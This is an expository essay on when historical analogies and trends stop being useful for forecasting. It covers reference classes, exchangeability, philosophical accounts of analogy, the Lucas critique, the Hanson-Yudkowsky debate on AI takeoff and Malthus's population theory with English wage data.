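# When historical analogies stop being useful for forecasting a future changed by technology

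## How people forecast from the past

Forecasting means using information from the past, the only kind available, to estimate what will happen. A forecaster may count how often something happened before, extend a series of measurements, compare the present with an earlier episode, or reason from causes identified through earlier observation. Some historians go further and propose cycles in which states or economies repeatedly pass through the same stages.

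Each of these methods assumes that the future will resemble the past in the respects that matter for the forecast. This is often true, but it fails when something new changes the causes that produced the past cases, because part of the evidence is then out of date. A merchant in the 1820s could use a log of earlier crossings under sail to estimate when a ship would reach New York. Once steamships took over the route, the log was a poor guide to crossing times, though its entries on winter storms were as useful as before. Forecasters disagree about how to recognise such a change and how much of the historical record (the past cases or data from which they draw a forecast) to keep using afterwards. They now argue about this most over artificial intelligence, but the problem is much older and applies to forecasting in general.

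### Four methods and one electricity bill

Suppose that a household wants to know in December whether its electricity bill for January will exceed £200.

The household might reason by analogy, inferring that because two cases are alike in some respects, they will be alike in another. The house next door is the same size, has the same number of people and had a £215 bill last January, so the household expects to pay more than £200. An analogy is quick because it needs only one past case, but anything odd about that case can distort the forecast. For example, the neighbour's bill might be high because of a pottery kiln.

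With more cases, the household can use a reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster assigns the new one. Suppose fifty houses on the estate share the same plan, and fifteen of them paid more than £200 last January. The base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurred within the reference class, is 15 in 50, or 30 per cent. This probability depends on the choice of class, and among houses with four occupants it might be 50 per cent. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) describes the general difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of the reference class. Past frequencies can give a single future event a probability only once it is assigned to a class, and different classes give different probabilities. The paper argues that this is less of a problem than it looks, since a forecaster can pick a method that should be calibrated on the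 cases that matter to them, so that events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time.

Trend extrapolation assumes that a measured quantity will keep changing at its past rate. If a household's last four January bills were £150, £160, £170 and £180, the forecast for next January is £190.

A causal model represents what produces the outcome and calculates the forecast from that. In an ordinary January the household uses 550 kilowatt-hours. At 30 pence each that comes to £165, and a standing charge of 50 pence a day adds £15.50, for a total of about £180. The tariff is fixed until spring, so the yearly rise that produced the trend will not happen this time. But one member of the family will be working from home, which should add another 100 kilowatt-hours, or £30, bringing the forecast to about £210.

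The answers disagree, but all of them rest on past information. Even the causal model takes its 550 kilowatt-hours from old meter readings. Its advantage is that it can use a fact about this January that no earlier bill reflects. But it leaves out any cause that nobody thought to include, such as a freezer with a failing seal.

### The textbook team

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave this contrast the names forecasters still use. People take the inside view when they forecast from the details and causes of the case at hand, and the outside view when they forecast from the outcomes of similar past cases. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman traces the distinction to a 1970s project for which he assembled a team to design a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools and write the textbook. The team included experienced teachers, some of his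 psychology students and Seymour Fox, a curriculum development expert and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education at the time.

After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The estimates clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

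Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage. Fox could think of quite a few. About 40 per cent, he said, had never finished. Of those that did, he could recall none that took less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman then asked whether the present team was better than the others in skills and resources. Fox thought it was slightly below average.

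The team carried on regardless and finished the book eight years later. By then Kahneman had left the team and the country. The ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no one ever used the textbook.

Fox knew the other teams' record when he wrote down his own estimate, but his estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers in general tend to see each problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios.

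The team also based its own forecast on the past. Its members knew how long two chapters had taken and projected that pace over the rest. Kahneman thinks the projection failed because those chapters were easier than the later ones and because the team's commitment was probably at its peak when it wrote them. Above all, the members made no allowance for events they could not have listed in advance, such as divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies. Work nearly stopped during some of these. Each event was improbable, but something of the sort was likely to happen over a long project, and the time earlier teams had taken already included such delays, whatever their causes.

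One story proves little, as Kahneman acknowledges. He calls the accuracy of the outside view in this instance "surely a fluke", and Fox was recalling an unstated number of teams from memory. The more modest case for the method is that a well-chosen reference class supplies a baseline prediction, the forecast someone would make knowing only the category to which a case belongs, which can then be adjusted using information about the particular case. Someone guessing the height of a woman in New York, knowing nothing else about her, should guess the average for women in the city. If they learn that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team, they should guess higher. The textbook team's baseline was a 40 per cent chance of failure and, if it succeeded, seven to ten years to finish. Fox's remark that the team was a little below average called for a slightly more pessimistic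 forecast than that, so an estimate of two years was far too low.

### Why the other teams were informative

Statisticians call the condition under which past cases can serve in this way exchangeability. Uncertain quantities are exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same however their labels are reordered. If 1 stands for a team that finishes and 0 for a team that gives up, a forecaster who regards three teams as exchangeable assigns the same probability to the sequences 1, 1, 0; 1, 0, 1; and 0, 1, 1. Knowing the teams' order or names would not change the forecast for the next one.

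Exchangeability describes the forecaster's information and need not describe the mechanism that produces the data. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, illustrate this with an urn that holds balls of two colours in unknown proportion. The draws are exchangeable for someone who judges that their order carries no information.

If the cases are exchangeable, the forecast for the next one can depend on the earlier ones only through the tally of how many there were and how many went each way. This justifies using a base rate, which is that tally without any other detail about the cases. Exchangeable cases need not be independent. If the forecaster had treated the teams as fully independent, he could have learned nothing about the next team from earlier ones, and Fox's memories would have been irrelevant. His memories were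 informative because all the teams faced the same unknown difficulty of finishing a new curriculum.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti put this into a theorem, which Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022), in *Six Statistical Senses*, give for outcomes of the yes-or-no kind. For an unlimited exchangeable sequence, the probability of any particular run of n results containing s successes is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dF(θ)

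Here θ is the long-run share of successes, and F describes what the forecaster believed about θ before seeing any cases. The right-hand side depends on the results only through s and n, so their order doesn't matter. Suppose the forecaster starts out regarding every value of θ as equally likely. The probability that the next case succeeds is then (s + 1)/(n + 2). If Fox had recalled ten teams, six of which finished, the chance for the next team would be 7/12, or about 58 per cent. With a hundred teams and sixty finishers, it would be 61/102, or just under 60 per cent. As the record grows, the forecaster's starting opinion matters less and the forecast approaches the base rate.

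Real cases seldom meet the condition strictly. Craiu and colleagues point out that tomorrow is clearly not exchangeable with today, if only because time runs one way. They argue that people usually mean something weaker, which is that once a forecaster has accounted for the known characteristics of the future case, the remaining uncertainty is exchangeable with the uncertainty in the past cases. The textbook team fits this reading well. Fox's ranking of its skills was a known characteristic, and it called for a small adjustment. The remaining uncertainty came from the illnesses, quarrels and official delays that strike long projects, and nobody had reason to think this team would have fewer of them than the others.

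De Finetti also studied partial exchangeability, which he saw as a type of analogical inference, according to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016). Under partial exchangeability, cases fall into groups. The order of cases within a group does not matter, but which group a case belongs to does, and the record of one group still gives some information about another. For example, teams that wrote mathematics textbooks might be one group and teams that wrote textbooks on decision making another. On this view, a reference class contains cases that the forecaster cannot usefully tell apart, while an analogy uses cases that differ in a known way but are still related.

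### How wide is the outside view?

The term "outside view" became popular, and Kokotajlo (2021), a forecaster of AI progress, argued in *Taboo “Outside View”* that people interested in the future of AI had come to use it for many unrelated methods. Besides reference class forecasting, he found the label applied to trend extrapolation, intuitive averages of several models, deference to experts or crowds, corrections for suspected bias, and reluctance to believe anything that sounds strange. He listed one well-known model of AI timelines both among the things people called outside views and among the things they called inside views. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

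Kokotajlo's main worry was that people were citing research on reference classes to give credibility to methods the research hadn't tested. That research had shown reference classes to be useful in some circumstances. Someone who feels that a community leans towards early dates, and so moves an estimate later by an amount that feels right, is using intuition to correct a bias, whereas the original lesson was that a reference class could correct it. Kokotajlo also distinguished reference classes from analogies, which rely on fewer cases and looser similarities. He proposed that people drop the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they were using.

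Kokotajlo's post opens by recounting a conversation. Someone had told him that, since no one has ever seen a takeoff of artificial general intelligence (a rapid climb in the abilities of AI systems that can do most kinds of mental work), any attempt to understand one must rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to count. The other person could fairly reply that a causal model of an event no one has seen may be unreliable too. But that is a reason to doubt every forecast of the event, and it doesn't supply the reference class that the outside view needs.

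*Taboo “Outside View”* also appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, where reviewers responded to it. One constantly found the broad distinction helpful in practice and thought a permanent ban on the terms far too absolute. This reviewer noted that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet no one proposes giving those words up, and thought it would be enough to ask speakers what they mean. Another liked the post but kept using the terms because they mark a real difference. In this reviewer's view, outside methods use patterns and the general shape of things, while inside methods use mechanisms and specific claims about how something works. Kokotajlo told the first reviewer that the moderate version was sensible but that he still stood by the stronger one. He doubted that whatever the wider collection of methods has in common matters much for how far to trust it.

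Both sides were reporting their own conversations, so we can't tell from the exchange how often the term misleads people. The distinction between patterns and mechanisms still seems worth keeping, because it lets a listener know what kind of argument to expect, though not how good it is. An argument from a reference class can at least be tested by asking whether its cases are exchangeable with the next one. There is no such test for reluctance to believe strange claims. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Inside vs. outside view* lists other senses, including the contrast between a first-person and a third-person perspective. From here on, "outside view" means only the use of a reference class, and the other methods go by their own names.

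### When something new enters

The household in the earlier example has always heated with gas, like every other house on the estate. In December it replaces its boiler with an electric heat pump. If the pump uses 600 kilowatt-hours in January, it adds £180 to the bill, roughly doubling it. The base rate of 30 per cent came from fifty houses whose heating used almost no electricity. Adding fifty more gas-heated houses to the class would make that rate more precise, but wouldn't make it more relevant to a house with a heat pump.

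The heat pump is a small example of a decisive factor, meaning something new that changes the causes behind a historical pattern, barely varied in the historical record, and strongly affects the outcome being forecast. Because it barely varied, its effect is hard to estimate from the record alone. If ten of the fifty houses had used heat pumps, the household could have made those ten its reference class. But none of the old bills come from a house with a heat pump, so the household has to use other information, such as the manufacturer's figures or the experience of another town.

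The old bills are still useful, though. The lights, oven and refrigerator will use about as much power as before, so the 550 kilowatt-hours still belong in the calculation. Separating old from new is easy for a household because its electricity use is the sum of what each appliance uses. Wars, economies and political orders are harder to separate into parts, and people often dispute whether the new factor is decisive at all. How useful is the historical record once such a factor appears?

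## What makes a historical analogy hold

The heat pump made the estate's old electricity bills a poor guide because heating affects how much electricity a house uses. Painting the front door green would have left the old bills as useful as ever, even if no other house on the estate had a green door. A new factor spoils a comparison with the past only if it affects whatever produced the past outcome. Philosophers of analogy have tried to state this condition exactly, and in 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory of AI, turned it into a warning about historical trends. The economist Robin Hanson disputed how he applied it, and one of Yudkowsky's own judgements about analogies turned out badly.

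### Why counting similarities fails

Philosophers call the familiar case in an analogy the "source" and the case they want to predict the "target". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

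In 1921, John Maynard Keynes named the parts of such an argument. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is the set of features of the source that nobody has yet been able to check in the target. The predicted feature, here life on Mars, comes from the neutral analogy. In 1785 the neutral analogy between the Earth and Mars was very large, since nobody knew much about air or water on Mars.

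Counting similarities isn't enough to judge an analogy. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless we know it to be irrelevant, but he seems to have rejected Reid's argument about the other planets because people knew so little about them. The philosopher Susan Stebbing considered the same similarities and found the argument suggestive, because Reid claimed so little.

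Some similarities do nothing to support an analogy, however many there are. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as" works among swans just as "has the same length as" works among line segments. In both cases, if one matches a second and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but the shared logic gives no reason to think that line segments of equal length do too.

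In 1966, Mary Hesse set out an analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Each row shows whether the two cases share a feature, and the source column shows how the source's features are connected, for example whether having a moon has anything to do with supporting life. Hesse required observable similarities between the two cases, causal connections among the source's features, and no known difference between the cases in the source's essential properties or causes. Physicists, for instance, had modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. Hesse held that this analogy was no longer acceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

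The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these rules are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity he made in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Pointed metal rods attracted the laboratory kind, so he predicted that they would also attract lightning and proposed an experiment to find out. His argument was a good one, even though he had only a strong correlation and knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties with attraction to pointed rods.

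Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps the useful part of Hesse's rules and has two conditions. First, the source must have a clear connection between the shared features and the predicted one, which Bartha calls the prior association. This connection can be a cause, a mathematical proof or some other definite relationship, though in history it will nearly always be a cause. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. This condition fails if there is a critical difference, meaning that the target lacks something the connection depended on. The heat pump is a critical difference by this standard, but the green door is not. A decisive factor is a critical difference between the case at hand and almost the whole historical record.

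### Attributes and relations

A forecaster applying Bartha's conditions looks for connections. The psychologist Dedre Gentner had earlier concluded that connections are also what people carry over when they understand an analogy. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), she separated attributes, which belong to a single thing, from relations, which hold between two or more. The sun's yellow color is an attribute, while a planet's revolving around the sun is a relation. People who hear that an atom is like the solar system infer that electrons revolve around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow.

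In Gentner's simplest example, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Only the relation of doubling matters. Likewise, a battery is like a reservoir because each stores energy and releases it to power something else. It doesn't matter that both are often cylindrical or that they differ in size.

People don't carry over every relation, either. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner argues that this is because mass belongs to a system in which mass, distance, attraction and orbit constrain one another. If the planet were the more massive body, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature isn't part of that system. She called the preference for connected relations systematicity. More than forty years later, *Analogy*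 (Gentner, 2025) still defines an analogy by a shared system of relations, whether or not the things related are themselves alike.

Many popular historical comparisons rest on shared attributes, such as two presidents both having been generals or two crashes both having come in October. A comparison between two governments that have borrowed heavily in a currency they cannot print is more promising, because their relation to their lenders can lead to default whatever the country's size or religion.

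However, a neat match of relations does not make a prediction likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the argument that because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, simple organisms might live, or might once have lived, on Mars. Antarctica resembles present-day Mars more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold hinders life, so the argument gives more support to life on ancient Mars, even though the match is worse. The forecaster still has to ask how each matched feature affects the outcome.

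### Should Athens fight Thebes?

Aristotle used a historical analogy to show how arguments from example work. The Thebans' war against their neighbours, the Phocians, was an evil to them, and from this he drew the general rule that fighting neighbours is an evil. Athens and Thebes were neighbours, so it would be an evil for Athens to fight Thebes. Aristotle gave no history of the war, but he presumably meant the Third Sacred War of 356 to 346 BC, and enough is known about it to test the analogy.

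Thebes appears in both cases, so the first step is to decide which city corresponds to which. Matching the cities by their attributes would pair Thebes with itself, while matching them by their relations puts Athens in the place of Thebes and Thebes in the place of Phocis.

| Feature | Thebes against Phocis | Athens against Thebes |
|---|---|---|
| Common border | Yes | Yes |
| Opponent's own army at the outset | Modest | Among the strongest in Greece |
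| Opponent's money for mercenaries | Treasure from the temple at Delphi | No comparable hoard |
| Attacker's food | Mostly from its own farmland | Much of it grain brought by sea |
| Strong power waiting nearby | Macedon | Macedon |

The next step is to find the prior association, which here is the reason the war was bad for Thebes. The only reason in Aristotle's rule is that the two sides were neighbours. That is plausibly part of the reason, because armies can easily raid farmland across a common border. But Athens imported much of its grain, so the same raids would have hurt it less.

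The war was also bad because it lasted ten years. The Phocians could hold out for so long because they had seized Delphi and spent its treasure on mercenaries. Thebes had no such treasure, a critical difference for anyone predicting another ten-year war. A war with Thebes might still have been long because its own army was so strong, but that is a new argument and would need evidence from other wars.

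Finally, the war exhausted Thebes, and the Thebans asked Philip II of Macedon to intervene. Philip ended the war in 346 BC and took over the Phocians' votes on the council that oversaw Delphi. He was just as close to Athens and Thebes afterwards, and just as ambitious. Nothing in the table breaks this connection.

The analogy therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Aristotle's. It gave Athens reason to fear that a long war with Thebes would benefit Macedon, but little reason to expect the war to last any particular length of time. It would also have been much less informative if there had been no strong power nearby, however many earlier wars between neighbours had ended badly. The analogy was never tested, because Athens allied with Thebes against Philip in 339 BC and both lost to him at Chaeronea the next year. An obvious weakness of this analysis is that I picked the causes from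 a single war, knowing how it ended. A forecaster would want to see the connection between exhaustion and conquest in several other wars before trusting it.

### A change one level down

Trends raise the same problem. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated how quickly an AI might be able to improve itself, in posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky wrote that he worries when an argument involves "generalizing a level N feature across a shift in level N − 1 causes". The level N feature is a pattern in the outcomes, such as a steady growth rate, and the level N − 1 causes are whatever produces those outcomes. Someone who extends the pattern without mentioning its causes is assuming that they will stay the same.

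Yudkowsky's example was Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had drawn graphs of computing power that extended far past the point where machines would outthink people. Yudkowsky objected that human engineers design the chips, and the time they need depends partly on how fast they think. Every point on the graph comes from a time when engineers' brains ran at the same speed. If much faster minds took over the design work, the old points would no longer show how long a doubling takes.

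Yudkowsky imagined designers who think a million times faster than people. Such a designer would do two years of human thinking in about 63 seconds. If chips kept doubling every two years by the calendar, each doubling would now take the equivalent of two million years of thinking. He found this so implausible that he was willing to predict faster progress despite the trend's whole record. He gave no new doubling time and allowed that computing power might rise rapidly to the limits set by physics and then stop. His caution was justified, because building a factory or testing a chip takes time that faster thinking cannot remove.

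He did not object to extending the trend over a period in which its causes would stay the same. He said in 2008 that he wouldn't bet against someone who extended it to 2015. Such a forecast still carried the ordinary risk of trend extrapolation. House prices, for example, had fallen after a long rise without any great change in how the housing market worked.

One reader pointed out that computers had been helping to design chips for years. Each generation of chips was harder to design, and engineers needed more help from computers just to keep the doubling time constant. A large increase in thinking power might therefore be used up on harder problems without speeding anything up. This is a good objection to forecasts about moderate increases, because the record contains many of them and the trend stayed steady throughout. It is a weaker objection to forecasts about a sudden millionfold increase,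 which has no precedent in the record.

### Directions without dates

Yudkowsky thought that what should replace an unreliable trend depends on the kind of problem. Engineers who understand every part precisely can calculate an outcome no one has seen before, as they did with the path of the first moon rocket. For a task that many people have attempted under similar conditions, such as writing a textbook, he recommended the outside view. But he thought the outside view also fails when the underlying causes have changed and there is no set of similar cases. For those problems he proposed the "weak inside view", in which the forecaster pictures the causal process and draws only loose conclusions, and only where the support strongly favors one side. This method might justify saying that progress should speed up, but not that the doubling time will halve.

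He had defended this division a few months earlier in an imaginary dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. In it, Plato argues that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must likewise come from death, and souls must survive. Phaecrinon, an invented character, objects that life might equally be like a candle, which burns down and doesn't light again the next day. They have no basis in the two comparisons for choosing between them, and Phaecrinon takes such a dispute as a sign that neither deserves much trust. The textbook team didn't have this problem, because other textbook teams were an obvious comparison.

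Plato reasonably replies that every software manager claims his project is different, and that if people may reject a reference class by pointing to differences, they will always find some. Phaecrinon accepts this danger but thinks the alternative is worse, because people who each find a different resemblance self-evident have nothing to investigate, whereas people who disagree about how a process works can look for evidence about its parts. Plato ends with a fair objection that arguing about causes may make agreement easier without making it any more likely to be right.

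### The Lucas critique

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. He objected to using the past relationship between two quantities to predict the effects of a new policy. People act on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the behaviour that produced the relationship.

Suppose that a country's inflation has moved unpredictably between 0 and 4 per cent for decades, and everyone expects 2 per cent. When prices rise faster than expected, firms earn more from their goods while wages stay at the level already agreed, so they hire more people. A statistician who compares inflation with unemployment finds that

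unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

with both in per cent. At 2 per cent inflation, unemployment is 5 per cent. The government reads the equation as a menu and decides to hold inflation at 6 per cent, expecting unemployment of 3 per cent.

In this imaginary economy, however, firms hire more only when inflation is higher than people expected. The relation that produced the data is

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

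While everyone expected 2 per cent inflation, the two equations gave the same results, so no one could have told them apart from the old data, however much there was. Under the new policy, they give the same results only at first. Once workers come to expect 6 per cent and bargain for higher wages, the term in brackets is zero and unemployment returns to 5 per cent, with inflation at three times its old rate.

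In Yudkowsky's terms, the measured link between inflation and unemployment is the level N feature, and people's expectations are among the level N − 1 causes. Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that a change of policy would not alter, such as people's tastes and the technology firms use. These models can handle a change of policy, but they still depend on lower-level causes staying the same. A new technology can change what firms are able to do, and then these models would fail too.

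### Hanson's hammer

Hanson grouped the arrivals of humans, farming and industry as sudden rises in the rate of growth and used them to forecast the next one. Yudkowsky kept calling this a surface analogy, which Hanson thought misdescribed his method. Hanson said he had first identified the pattern and then used ideas from the study of economic growth to explain its deeper causes.

In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", one of the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson argued that whether a feature is deep or shallow depends on the question. An abstraction leaves out some details to bring out others, and different questions need different abstractions. How hard a hammer hits depends on its length and the mass of its head. Whether it is safe to hold up in a thunderstorm depends on whether it is long and conducts electricity. Comparing a hammer with a mask because they have similar colours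 is superficial if someone wants to know how much effort it takes to carry the hammer, but sensible if they want to hang it on a wall.

Yudkowsky replied that people choose abstractions by thinking about causes. Hanson had listed volume and mass as the features that matter for carrying a hammer in a tool kit. But shape matters too, since a thin pin ten feet long has very little volume and would still be hard to pack. Anyone can see this by imagining trying to fit the pin in the bag. In Yudkowsky's view, Hanson's category of sudden rises in growth needed a similar causal justification before it could support a forecast.

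Bartha's conditions partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson was right that relevance depends on the conclusion, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also makes in criticizing Hesse. But grouping farming with industry because both raised growth only describes the outcomes. The grouping supports a forecast if growth theory can identify what raised growth in each case and show that the same thing could happen again. Hanson believed it could, and noted that thousands of researchers had tested the theory's concepts over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had developed many of his concepts himself. Still, Hanson put the chance that his series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

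Hanson also had a more general reason to distrust causal stories. A comment on *The Outside View's Domain* quotes him as writing in 2007 that most, perhaps all, ways of overcoming bias seem to let an outside view overrule an inside view. The textbook team's causal story about its own progress was badly wrong. Causal stories can also be wrong when optimism plays no part. Aristotle explained the saltiness of the sea by comparing it with sweat, and supported this with the principle that everything that grows leaves an earthy residue. He had stated a prior association, as Bartha asks, but it was false.

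Yudkowsky's sensible safeguard was to draw a conclusion only when the support is lopsided, but the person who judges that is usually the person who thought of the story. It would help to know how causal reasoning and trend extrapolation have fared when they disagreed about a case in which the causes had changed. Yudkowsky asked for such a record and said he found it hard to think of a single case. A reader offered two ventures, the hypertext project Xanadu and the computer maker Star Bridge, that ran into trouble by planning on progress faster or slower than Moore's Law. But human engineers designed the chips throughout, so these cases show only that it is risky to plan against a trend while its causes persist.

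### Can an undated prediction be wrong?

Another reader complained that a prediction with no date can't be refuted. If someone predicts that people will one day copy human minds into computers, and nobody has done it by 2060, they can still say it will happen later. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a problem, but said he couldn't make up numbers he didn't have.

The complaint applies to some claims from the weak inside view more than others. "If engineers came to think a million times faster, chips would improve faster" has no date, but if the engineers sped up and the chips didn't, Yudkowsky would have lost the argument, and he said he would be indignant. "Minds like that will exist one day" is much harder to refute, but the reader suggested a way to get at least a rough answer about timing. A person is given a million valuable tokens to spread over the next hundred years, and receives only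 those placed on the year the event happens. Most people would spread them unevenly, and their choices would show when they thought the event was more or less likely.

Forecasters have a practical reason to estimate dates. As a third reader pointed out, someone who expects a danger next year should act differently from someone who expects it in 2100. Anyone making plans therefore has to assume some range of dates, even if they never write it down. A forecast that gives only a direction is still useful when the causes support nothing more precise, but forecasters should give a wide range of dates when other evidence allows one.

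### The neural network mistake

Yudkowsky's dismissal of neural networks is the most awkward case for his view. Neural networks are computer programs made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. In June 2008 he used them as his main example of bad reasoning by analogy. Some people, he wrote, expected a network to become intelligent because it was massively parallel and interconnected, like a brain. He compared the approach to making a voodoo doll, and replied that earthworms have neurons too and that the artificial units resembled real neurons about as closely as a ball bearing resembles a foot.

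Neural networks now underlie the leading AI systems, and a later reader quoted the passage and commented that it had aged poorly. Some readers had objected at the time that few researchers expected intelligence to appear just because a network looked like a brain, and that most were using networks to solve particular problems. Yudkowsky replied that he respected such work, but named one company that he thought fit his description.

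Part of his argument still holds. Resembling a brain was not enough to make a network succeed, and many networks with the same general design did nothing impressive. The later, successful ones also needed effective training methods, a great deal of data and much faster computers. Someone who had predicted success in 2008 only because brains are also made of connected units would have been right without a good reason.

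But Yudkowsky went further than calling the reason bad. He wrote that one might as well build a computer in the shape of a little person and expect it to walk as build a neural network and expect it to think. The comparison fails because a doll's shape has nothing to do with how people walk, whereas adjusting the connections between many simple units turned out to be a powerful way for a machine to learn. By Bartha's standard, the researchers' analogy, like Franklin's, had a possible prior association that nobody could yet state fully. Hanson had warned in the same discussion that what looks like a surface similarity to one person may be a causal one to somebody who knows the subject better. Neither Yudkowsky nor anyone else knew which features of the brain produce intelligence, so he had no grounds for saying that this one was irrelevant.

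## Malthus and a pattern that held for centuries and then failed

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Robert Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* that most people's living standards could not rise far for long. He based this on a cause, the tendency of population to outgrow the food supply, as well as on past experience, and later research has found that this cause explains much of the history before him. His forecast still failed, because a century later England had more than three times as many people, and they were far better off than their ancestors.

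### The argument of the *Essay*

Malthus assumed that people need food and that the passion between the sexes will not fade. He based the second assumption on history. In an extract reprinted in the Modern History Sourcebook, he observed that nobody had made any progress towards extinguishing this passion, and that it seemed as strong as it had been two or four thousand years earlier.

Malthus estimated how fast a population grows with little to hold it back from the United States, where food was plentiful, people married early and the population had doubled in twenty-five years. He allowed that British farmers might double their harvest in the next twenty-five years, but assumed they could add at most the same amount again in each later twenty-five-year period. If Britain began with seven million people and just enough food for them, after a century at these rates it would have 112 million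 people and food for 35 million.

A population can't outgrow its food supply for long, so something has to slow its growth. This can be a positive check, which raises deaths through hunger or disease, or a preventive check, which lowers births, for example when couples put off marrying until they can afford a household. Malthus thought that the populations of all living things pressed on their food supply, and he called this a law that "we can have no reason to expect will change" (quoted in Macfarlane, 2002).

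### The model behind it

Economists usually write the argument as a small model. When wages are high, people have more children and fewer people die, so the population grows. When wages are low, it shrinks. The wage in turn depends on how many people share the land:

w = A(L/N)ᵃ

Here w is the real wage, meaning what a worker's pay can buy. L is the amount of land, N is the number of people, and A is the level of technology, meaning anything that lets the same people produce more from the same land. The exponent a sets how much crowding lowers the wage. If a is 0.5, putting four times as many people on the same land halves the wage.

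Suppose a valley has 1,000 people who each earn ten sacks of grain a year, and that at this wage births equal deaths. A better plough then doubles A, and at first everyone earns twenty sacks. More children are born and more of them survive, so the population grows and the wage starts to fall. It returns to ten sacks only when the population reaches 4,000. By then crowding has cancelled the benefit of the plough, births equal deaths again, and people are as poor as before. Even if the population grew by 1 per cent a year throughout, this would take about 140 years, so several generations could reasonably believe that life had improved for good.

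*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 1997) gives two historical examples. The potato allowed Ireland's population to grow greatly in the century before the Great Famine, but the Irish lived no better. China's advanced farming methods produced high yields per acre and a dense population, but did not lift living standards above subsistence. Klemp reports that in 2011 Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor compared a large sample of pre-industrial countries and found that better technology had no long-run effect on living standards. Theories of secular cycles, in which agrarian states rise and fall over two to three centuries, build on the same mechanism.

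### The condition for escape

A single invention cannot raise wages permanently in this model, but a steady stream of inventions can if it is fast enough. With a fixed amount of land, the equation for the wage implies that

growth of wages = growth of A − a × growth of N

If a is 0.5 and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, technology has to improve by 0.5 per cent a year to keep wages level. If it improves by 0.3 per cent, wages fall by 0.2 per cent a year, and if it improves by 0.8 per cent, they rise by 0.3 per cent.

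Population growth also responds to wages, which makes escape harder. If technology improves by 0.1 per cent a year, the wage settles at the level where the population grows by 0.2 per cent a year. Doubling the pace of invention leads to a somewhat higher wage and faster population growth, but the wage still levels off. It keeps rising only if technology improves too fast to be offset by the fastest population growth that higher wages can bring about. If that growth is 1 per cent a year, technology must improve by more than 0.5 per cent a year. At the American rate of about 2.8 per cent, the threshold would be 1.4 per cent.

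Centuries of data from below the threshold rate of technological progress would show one invention after another with no lasting gain in wages. Someone who extrapolated from that record would be assuming, perhaps without noticing, that technology would keep improving slowly. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that productivity in England did not grow at all before 1600. The rate of technological progress was therefore a decisive factor that had hardly varied in the record. A change in that rate was enough to make the forecast wrong, even though the Malthusian equation still held.

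### Three records of English wages

England has unusually good evidence on this because its parishes kept registers of baptisms, marriages and burials from the sixteenth century. The historians Tony Wrigley and Roger Schofield used these records to reconstruct birth and death rates for every year from 1541. They concluded that before the Industrial Revolution the population could grow by about 0.5 per cent a year without pushing wages down.

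Estimates of past wages depend on whose pay historians measure and how. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, compare three series. Gregory Clark's index of daily wages stood at 52.8 in 1570 and 51.2 in 1799, then grew by 1.26 per cent a year until 1850. This is the classic picture of wages that stay flat for a long time and then suddenly rise. Robert Allen's series is flat to 1850, but it covers building workers in London, who did not share in the growing prosperity of the industrial North.

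The third series starts from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's estimates of annual earnings. Between the late sixteenth and early nineteenth centuries people worked more days each year, so their annual earnings grew even while their daily pay did not. This series is flat until 1660 and then rises by 0.45 per cent a year, although the population grew from 5.3 million in 1660 to 7.2 million in 1780. By this measure the pattern had begun to fail more than a century before Malthus described it. But part of the gain came from working more days, which people cannot keep doing indefinitely.

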